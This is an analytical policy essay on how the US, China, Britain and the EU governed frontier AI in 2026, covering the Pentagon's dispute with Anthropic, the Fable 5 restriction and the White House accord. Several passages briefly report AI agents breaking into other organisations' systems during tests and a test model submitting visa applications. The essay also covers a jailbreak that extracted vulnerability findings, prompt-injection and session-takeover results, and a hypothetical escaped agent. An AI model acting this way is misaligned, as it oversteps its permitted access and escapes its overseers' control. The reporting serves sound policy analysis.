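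Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's ruling stops it from applying the wider ban.

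### The National Security Agency and Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed several agencies on it before offering it to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The government did not dispute this in court. Amodei also met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together.

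The evidence that the NSA used Mythos is weaker. Around the same time, news organisations reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Judge Lin cited these reports to question whether the government feared sabotage, but did not rule on their accuracy. The Cairo Review makes the more specific claim that the NSA was looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks, but this also rests on press reports. If the NSA used Mythos, that would be especially awkward for the Pentagon, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

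The reports are plausible, since finding flaws in foreign networks is part of the agency's job. They also suggest that the government was willing to work with Anthropic when it needed the company's technology. An official could argue that searching for software flaws is less risky than running a model during combat, where a refusal might lead to deaths. That argument supports keeping Claude out of combat systems, but Trump and Hegseth ordered much more than that.

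### Safety limits or civilian control?

The dispute can look like a government overriding safety limits. The Pentagon demanded permission for two uses that Anthropic opposed. Anthropic knew how its models failed and said they were not ready for the first. It thought the second would let the state watch its own citizens in ways the law had not foreseen. In October, seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the appeals court that punishing a company over its limits would discourage safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

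The dispute can also look like an elected government refusing to let a supplier set military policy. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in August, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that missions depend on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses. The appeals court majority took a similar view, stating that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). People who dislike Hegseth's choices may still not want chief executives to decide which wars or weapons are acceptable, since a company with fewer scruples would have the same power.

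The second view is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had offered to help with and Lin said the Pentagon could do. That view doesn't justify stopping contractors from using Claude for civilian work or ordering the Treasury to drop it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers and did not impose comparable sanctions on Google. The 2026 sanctions therefore look more like an attempt to force a company to comply than a defence of a principle about who sets policy.

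"Elected government" also includes Congress, which could pass a law setting out when the armed forces may use AI to monitor Americans or select human targets. Both sides could accept such a law without giving up their principles, since Anthropic objected partly to gaps in existing law and the Pentagon promised to obey the law. Without new legislation, the limits depend on companies' contracts and on how the executive branch interprets existing laws.

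### Warnings and usefulness

There is little sign that warnings about AI danger prompted either the commission's proposal or the Pentagon's demands. The commission justified its proposal by citing China's ambitions. For the Pentagon, the models' usefulness seems to have been enough reason to want them, and agencies were already using Claude in 2024 because it helped with their work. Hegseth's January strategy had a section on responsible AI whose title promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

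Mythos is a harder case because intelligence officers briefed on why the model was dangerous would also have learned why they should want it. Outsiders could not tell whether the danger or the model's usefulness mattered more.

Officials used the language of AI danger mostly against Anthropic. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Two judges raised similar worries at the May hearing, and one called the model unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models, which are also black boxes. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI to support the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs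 Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Nothing suggests that those statements influenced the original decision.

Hegseth's announcement was still a securitising move. He said that Anthropic endangered American troops, and he demanded measures beyond ordinary procurement. He named an American company as the threat, rather than AI or China. One court rejected this claim and the other accepted a narrower version of it.

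### Applying the four tests

The Pentagon's arrangements look military when judged by who can stop the work. Anthropic can refuse to supply a new model, but it can't switch off one the Pentagon already has. The lawsuits were about whether the government could exclude and punish a supplier, so neither court decided whether the armed forces may use AI in lethal weapons. Apart from the president and the Pentagon, only Congress is well placed to stop that use.

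The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, which is a real safeguard. But Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests and can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov records for users' requests. If the model fails during an operation, Anthropic's engineers, who are best able to correct the next version, will learn only what the Pentagon chooses to tell them, and other developers and the public may learn nothing.

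The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic paid for integrating AI across the department, which suggests that the Pentagon wanted to use AI more than it wanted safety research. The agreement is weak evidence of this, because the amount spent on testing does not seem to be public.

The Pentagon demanded contracts that allow all lawful uses of AI, including lawful surveillance of Americans. These demands went beyond the rivalry with China, though nobody can yet say what the Pentagon would do if the threat from China faded.

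## Has the United States government used its influence to make AI safer?

Since 2023 the US government has tested AI models for dangerous abilities, forced one off the market for 18 days and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Most of these measures were meant to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing AI. The 2023 executive order listed loss of control over AI among the dangers, but the government's testing mandate in 2025 did not include it. The government addressed it again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but by then the measures that dealt with it were voluntary.

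### Reporting and testing from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any developer had used at the time. The reports also had to cover how developers protected the models' weights. The order listed three dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

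The Commerce Department began demanding reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring them every quarter, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The department did not publish what companies had told it, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports led anyone to change a model.

The Biden administration also created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test important models before release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested one model from each company.

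In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, more importantly, changed its mandate. He told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for backdoors in foreign models, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. He didn't list loss of control over AI, but the administration's AI plan the following month recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

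CAISI still did useful work. In 2025 its testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That September CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. This was useful for buyers to know, but Lutnick also used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI.

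### Voluntary access before release

Trump signed his own order on AI security on 2 June 2026, after withdrawing an earlier version in late May. Under its voluntary scheme, companies give officials 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and keep the companies' information confidential. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Responsibility is spread across many parts of government. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it dealt with the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and several security agencies while the government was developing this approach.

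Keeping benchmarks secret prevents developers from training a model to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether they measure the right things. Checking models before release is also too late for some dangers. It would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests.

Developers may have less choice in practice than the order gives them. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives believed the government now expected early access and constant consultation about major launches. The Commerce Department had also published, then quickly removed, a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing.

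### The 18-day restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

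Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order cited national security without giving details. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, told the government before it told Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. Security researchers normally tell a product's maker first so that it can fix the problem.

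Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed how much it mattered. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research.

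These objections come from the company and from an expert who saw the report through the company. The government published no technical case against them, so it's hard to know whether officials had other evidence. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the restriction.

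Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to models and safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

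The new classifier made Fable 5 slightly safer, but an attacker could apparently have got the same information from another company's model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, and for two weeks the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair critical software had to rely on weaker models. The early access and the promise to report jailbreaks will probably do more for safety than the restriction did, if Anthropic keeps to both.

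The episode also showed that the executive branch could decide on a release whenever it chose to use export control law. Ten days after Trump signed an order that avoided licensing, Commerce had used that law to require what was in effect a licence. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that House members from both parties asked for the legal justification on 18 June. The Cairo Review described release authority as unclear that month, but by the end of June Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

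The US government would probably not have taken the country's strongest public model offline if it cared only about beating China. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts might explain the decision, but officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That makes a real fear of cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process.

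The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak Amazon discovered would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could use such a scale to set a threshold for acting, but it would need to check the scores itself because the companies have an interest in low ones.

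### Proposals for public ownership

Around the time of the restriction, some politicians wanted the government to own part of the laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% stake in large AI companies, and senior Trump officials reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to R Street. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which was presented as a way for citizens to share the gains from AI (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). No such deal seems to have been reached by early December 2026.

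These proposals were mostly about money, and a government stake could weaken safety enforcement. Kalash points out that a state may be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic in June, switching off Fable 5 would have cost the public money. He would put any shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power. That would reduce the conflict of interest but also remove most of the influence that safety advocates might want from ownership.

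Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill deals with danger more directly, referring to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. Almost the same words appeared in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models and develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Officials would plan for nationalisation, but the bill would not authorise it. Neither proposal seems to have become law. They are among the few federal texts to connect state ownership with loss of control over AI, although the department they would put in charge also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

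David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, opposes nationalisation and has argued that the laboratories' own warnings invite it. The Cairo Review similarly argues that when Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, it accepted the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products.

The Fable 5 restriction partly supports Sacks. A few software vulnerabilities would hardly have alarmed Washington if Anthropic had not said that the underlying model could find and exploit them better than almost any human expert. But government testers could have discovered that themselves, and hospitals and banks would have had less warning if Anthropic had said nothing. The restriction also fell far short of nationalisation and ended in under three weeks.

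### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" from that day, regardless of how capable it is.

According to the text in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must check that these controls work, an independent auditor must also assess them, and a board committee must receive the reports. The promise to monitor training addresses loss of control more directly than anything the administration had previously done.

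The accord isn't enforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said it might make sense to turn its steps into law later (Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, which relays Reuters). Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the president had answered the companies' warnings by renaming the technology and asking them to regulate themselves.

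RedState, which supports Trump, pointed out that the accord doesn't say what standards the companies must meet. The standards were still unsettled when officials met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company would also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date. Some auditors may therefore start work before the standards are set.

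### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton's job connects the force to intelligence work, but he has spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and had run the intelligence agencies for only two months. He has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

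He argues that moving quickly is safer. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that being first would help the country deal with the risks. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a lead, but with a promise to use part of it to work on safety.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to finish its work. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use dangers, and on "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Sacks will lead the study. The task force's members didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

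Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, is designing the system that laboratories will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Prompt reports of such cases would be a clear improvement, but a company may be less candid with an official whose department has tried to exclude it from government work. Airline pilots, by contrast, can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

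Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has formed a task force. Its founding memo of 13 October focuses on misuse by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders also wants to press companies to control how their systems behave. But the task force has taken over a group that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same lawyers could therefore end up enforcing safeguards at one company while challenging a state law that requires them at another.

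### Talks with China

The Cairo Review reports that Mythos was the main reason American and Chinese officials considered a dialogue on AI before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. On 25 September, after the two presidents met again, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. It is unclear what the talks have produced.

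An incident channel could matter a great deal if, for example, an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese government network. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an NSA attack, and the channel would let the US government explain what had happened before they retaliated. This would work only if the Chinese officials believed the explanation, which is more likely if the two governments have already exchanged some technical information.

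Trump has been inconsistent about going further. Four days after the announcement, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's December report on the accord, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, links to an article saying that the two leaders had agreed on the need for safety measures.

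### Misuse and loss of control

| Measure | Main danger | Compulsory? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duty | Misuse and loss of control | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| CAISI testing | Misuse | No | Continuing |
| June 2026 order | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | No | In force |
| Fable 5 restriction | Misuse by foreigners | Yes | Lifted after 18 days |
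| White House accord | Both | No | First deadline is 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force | Both | No new rules | Report not yet due |
| Justice Department task force | Mostly misuse | Enforces existing law | Newly formed |
| Talks with China | Incidents of either kind | No | Results unclear |

The only compulsory measure here that covered loss of control lasted less than 15 months and produced no public findings. The voluntary measures are too recent to judge.

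Measures against misuse mostly control who may use a model and for what, which does little if the model itself is the danger. The Fable 5 order would have let any American use the model, but an American user could cause an accident just as serious as a foreigner could. Stronger security helps with both dangers if it stops a model from copying its own weights or reaching the internet. Officials also have more experience with misuse. They know how to investigate a hacker, but researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model would resist correction.

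The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed this more than years of warnings had. The accord's wording on unintended hacking closely matches what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had just done. This suggests that the government responds to loss of control once it looks like a computer crime, and may respond more slowly when there is no victim to complain.

### Four tests of the safety measures

The government showed that it could stop a release within hours, which is the best evidence that its influence can serve safety. But the officials who stopped Fable 5 answered to the president, and no independent body could have forced them to act or to stop. An export control doesn't prevent American agencies from using a model that foreigners can't have, and none of the measures let a regulator halt training.

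Safety findings reach officials more easily than anyone else. The benchmarks are classified, the accord sends auditors' reports to company boards, and the force's reporting system is meant to inform the government. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, when AI companies made discoveries that affected widely used encryption, the NSA and two other federal bodies issued a joint public statement. The government also joined the companies in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Foreign governments and banks need that warning as much as American agencies do. In the 1970s, the NSA would probably have tried to stop such work from being published.

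Little public money has gone to safety testing. Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic is now lending the government staff and computing power to test the company's models. That may be the quickest way to improve the tests, but it leaves the testers partly dependent on the company they are testing. None of the force's four leaders is an AI safety researcher.

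Nobody can yet observe what the government would do if China fell behind. The accord's four commitments don't mention a rival, so the companies would have no reason to drop them. The force might not last, because Trump tasked it with keeping America ahead. He has also cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI or slow it down. If he meant it, a large American lead should make him more willing to regulate AI and to slow it down.

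## Have China, Britain and the European Union responded differently?

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, Britain and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. Despite this shared warning, China has concentrated on what chatbots tell the public, Britain on testing models, and the EU on product law. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the three has started a Manhattan Project for AI. None has put its military AI under an independent safety regulator either.

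### The same words, different rules

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analyses official AI texts from the EU, China and the United States. It identifies words that appear close together more often than chance would predict, then ranks terms by their links to other well-connected terms. In the EU texts, the top term is "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets legal requirements. In the Chinese texts, it is AI-generated content, followed by labelling. The word most closely tied to "safety" is "health" in the EU texts and "stability" in the Chinese ones.

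The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can call for *anquan* without saying whether the aim is to prevent accidents, protect secrets or keep order. The choice of texts also affects the comparison, because a binding European law and a Chinese strategy document would use different words even if their authors agreed. No military term ranks near the top in any of the three networks, but Guo and Zhang mainly studied civilian policy, so their results show how regulators think about AI rather than how armed forces use it.

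### How China steers private laboratories

China's central government presented AI as a security issue. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that it did so to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Local governments write their own AI plans from fairly general instructions, so Beijing needs their enthusiasm as well as obedience. Zeng attributes the security language to old anxieties about technology, the regime's concern for its own survival, and great-power competition. On this account, the government mainly wanted effort from its audience, rather than the exceptional powers usually sought in securitisation theory.

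*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear losing ground to the United States and fear for the regime's ideology and stability. They regulated generative AI in response to these fears, neither of which was about people losing control of AI.

Zeng warned in 2021 that techno-nationalism could turn China's AI industry inward and damage it. The country's leading models don't yet show much damage. Chinese companies give many of them away, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

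The Chinese government has left most of the country's leading AI companies in private hands but still influences them, an approach best described by the Cairo Review's term "state steering". *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) calls Chinese technology policy since 2012 "comprehensive securitization", but that label is too broad to explain why most of these companies remain private. State-owned companies are helping to build the computing power that Chinese laboratories need, and many of the laboratories' customers are state bodies. Laboratories must also register their public models and follow informal instructions from officials. The state can also gain influence through a small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of a major subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with the right to appoint a director.

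Beijing has little reason to seize a laboratory because it has so many other instruments. After a seizure, the best researchers might leave, and the state could end up owning a company that had fallen behind. A commentator in the Cairo Review expects harder measures only in exceptional conditions, such as an indispensable laboratory resisting guidance, a serious safety or political incident, or a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the commentator expects officials to begin with tighter licences and compulsory access to models. This forecast fits China's treatment of Alibaba, which regulators fined 18 billion yuan in 2021 without taking it over.

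Official texts describe the aim as "coordinating development and security", which means planning economic growth and state control together. Because *anquan* is so broad, officials can cite the phrase both when they speed up AI adoption to reduce dependence on American technology and when they hold back a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects. It is therefore hard to tell from the slogan whether they will favour speed or caution.

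### Military links and safety rules in China

China's policy of military–civil fusion encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The Cairo Review goes too far in claiming there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the military. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports to Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and accused it of helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu denied this. Reuters later reported that Chinese military purchasing documents referred to DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those models, so the military may be using them without the company's help.

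A Chinese laboratory would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse a military customer and challenge the government in court. The Cairo Review says that Chinese scholars recognise dangers from military AI, from autonomous weapons to superintelligence, but want stronger state control to deal with them and don't expect a private company to have a veto. Chinese analysts also see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that the US government won't let private safety commitments limit its security policy. American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. Each government can therefore mistake the other's domestic controls for preparations for war.

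China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and the services' output must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. Chinese regulators therefore have more settled authority over the release of AI than American regulators do, but they use it mainly to control the content that models produce. The 2023 rules exempt AI that an organisation doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory's internal models or the army's.

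In China, loss of control appears mainly in voluntary documents, including a national safety framework that a standards committee revised in 2025. China also has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network of existing research bodies and lacks a regulator's power over companies. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) consider the association's creation a pivotal moment for Chinese work on frontier AI, though they expect it to face substantial difficulties at home.

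### From safety to security in Britain

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, so its referent objects were both the nation and humanity. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for early tests: abilities useful to attackers, harms to society such as discrimination, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of control. The institute would not regulate AI or take responsibility for release decisions.

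On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and continue working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. But he warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves", so loss of control remained within its remit.

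The government played down the change. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. Their claim has some support, since the taskforce that became the institute had the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. British officials had also been merging AI policy with cybersecurity since ChatGPT appeared, according to PRIO's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*. But the remit in the founding document explicitly included bias and discrimination, so Kyle did narrow it.

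The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports critics' fears that the government was making a larger shift, from safety to national security. AI Now (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain would focus on using frontier models in defence. Kyle's letter describes that partnership as assessing what dual-use models can do, which is different from deploying them. However, the government was expanding military AI elsewhere. In May 2025 it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons, a plan that probably didn't depend on renaming the institute.

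The institute's later work is better evidence of its focus than its name. Two months after the name change, it published tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. These tests concern what a model might do on its own, not whether it could help a criminal, so a security body can still study loss of control. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, a subject from the original list of harms to society.

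The institute also stayed out of the defence ministry. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. On 29 November the institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the institute's conclusions to a parliamentary committee the next day. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries to keep AI under human control, with independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The proposal was an attempt at macrosecuritisation, and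 came 21 months after an earlier British government had put "security" in the institute's name. Nobody yet knows whether the other G20 governments will accept the compact.

Burnham asked companies to cooperate but did not compel them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" and examine how to report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. Until it does, a company could withdraw the institute's early access to its models.

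### The EU's AI Act and its military exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers must document a model and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code from 2025 explains how to comply and names four dangers that developers must assess, including loss of control. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and require them to withdraw a model from the European market.

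The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. It exists mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so it isn't good evidence that European officials wanted to militarise AI. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to a fire service's use of a system lent by an army, and to a model on general sale that soldiers also use.

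The gap would be largest if a government ordered its own frontier model. The French armed forces ministry already has an agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI company. If a developer trained a model only for military use, it could argue that it had no duty to test the model for loss of control or to report an escape to the AI Office. Lawyers could dispute this because the exclusion covers AI "systems" while the strictest duties apply to "models", but the Act would probably not cover a model that never went on the market anyway. An AI agent that escaped from a defence laboratory could be as dangerous as one that escaped from a company, and European regulators might have no right to investigate it.

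Other rules cover part of the gap. International humanitarian law applies to attacks that use AI, and the European Defence Fund is barred from funding weapons that attack people without meaningful human control. Neither set of rules requires an independent expert to test whether a military model would resist correction. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which both Britain and the EU have signed, also excludes national defence.

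### Three governments and four tests

| Test | China | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work? | Party and state officials | Ministers within existing law, while the institute can only advise | The Commission can remove models from the market, but not military systems |
| Who sees the safety findings? | Mostly officials | Ministers, developers and often the public | Mostly the AI Office |
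| Where do money and staff go? | Industry, internal control and largely secret military work | Safety testing and a growing military programme | Regulation, computing and a separate defence fund |
| What if the rival threat faded? | Rules on content would probably stay | Work on misuse and loss of control would still be needed | Developers' duties would stay the same |

The EU comes closest to giving the power to stop a model to a body with no military use for it, the European Commission. But the Commission has a stake in the decision because it also wants a European AI industry, and it can't halt a training run in California. Chinese officials can intervene much earlier, but they answer to the same leadership that commands the army.

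Britain has the best record of publishing what it finds. The institute expected its hardest cyber test to last for months, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The institute told the prime minister first and then published the result at the start of December. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks, though OpenAI had given the public version stronger safeguards.

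British spending is harder to classify as military or safety spending. The October 2026 budget gave the institute an extra £120 million and put £40 million into a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The budget also gave the army £400 million for drones. The institute is still well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

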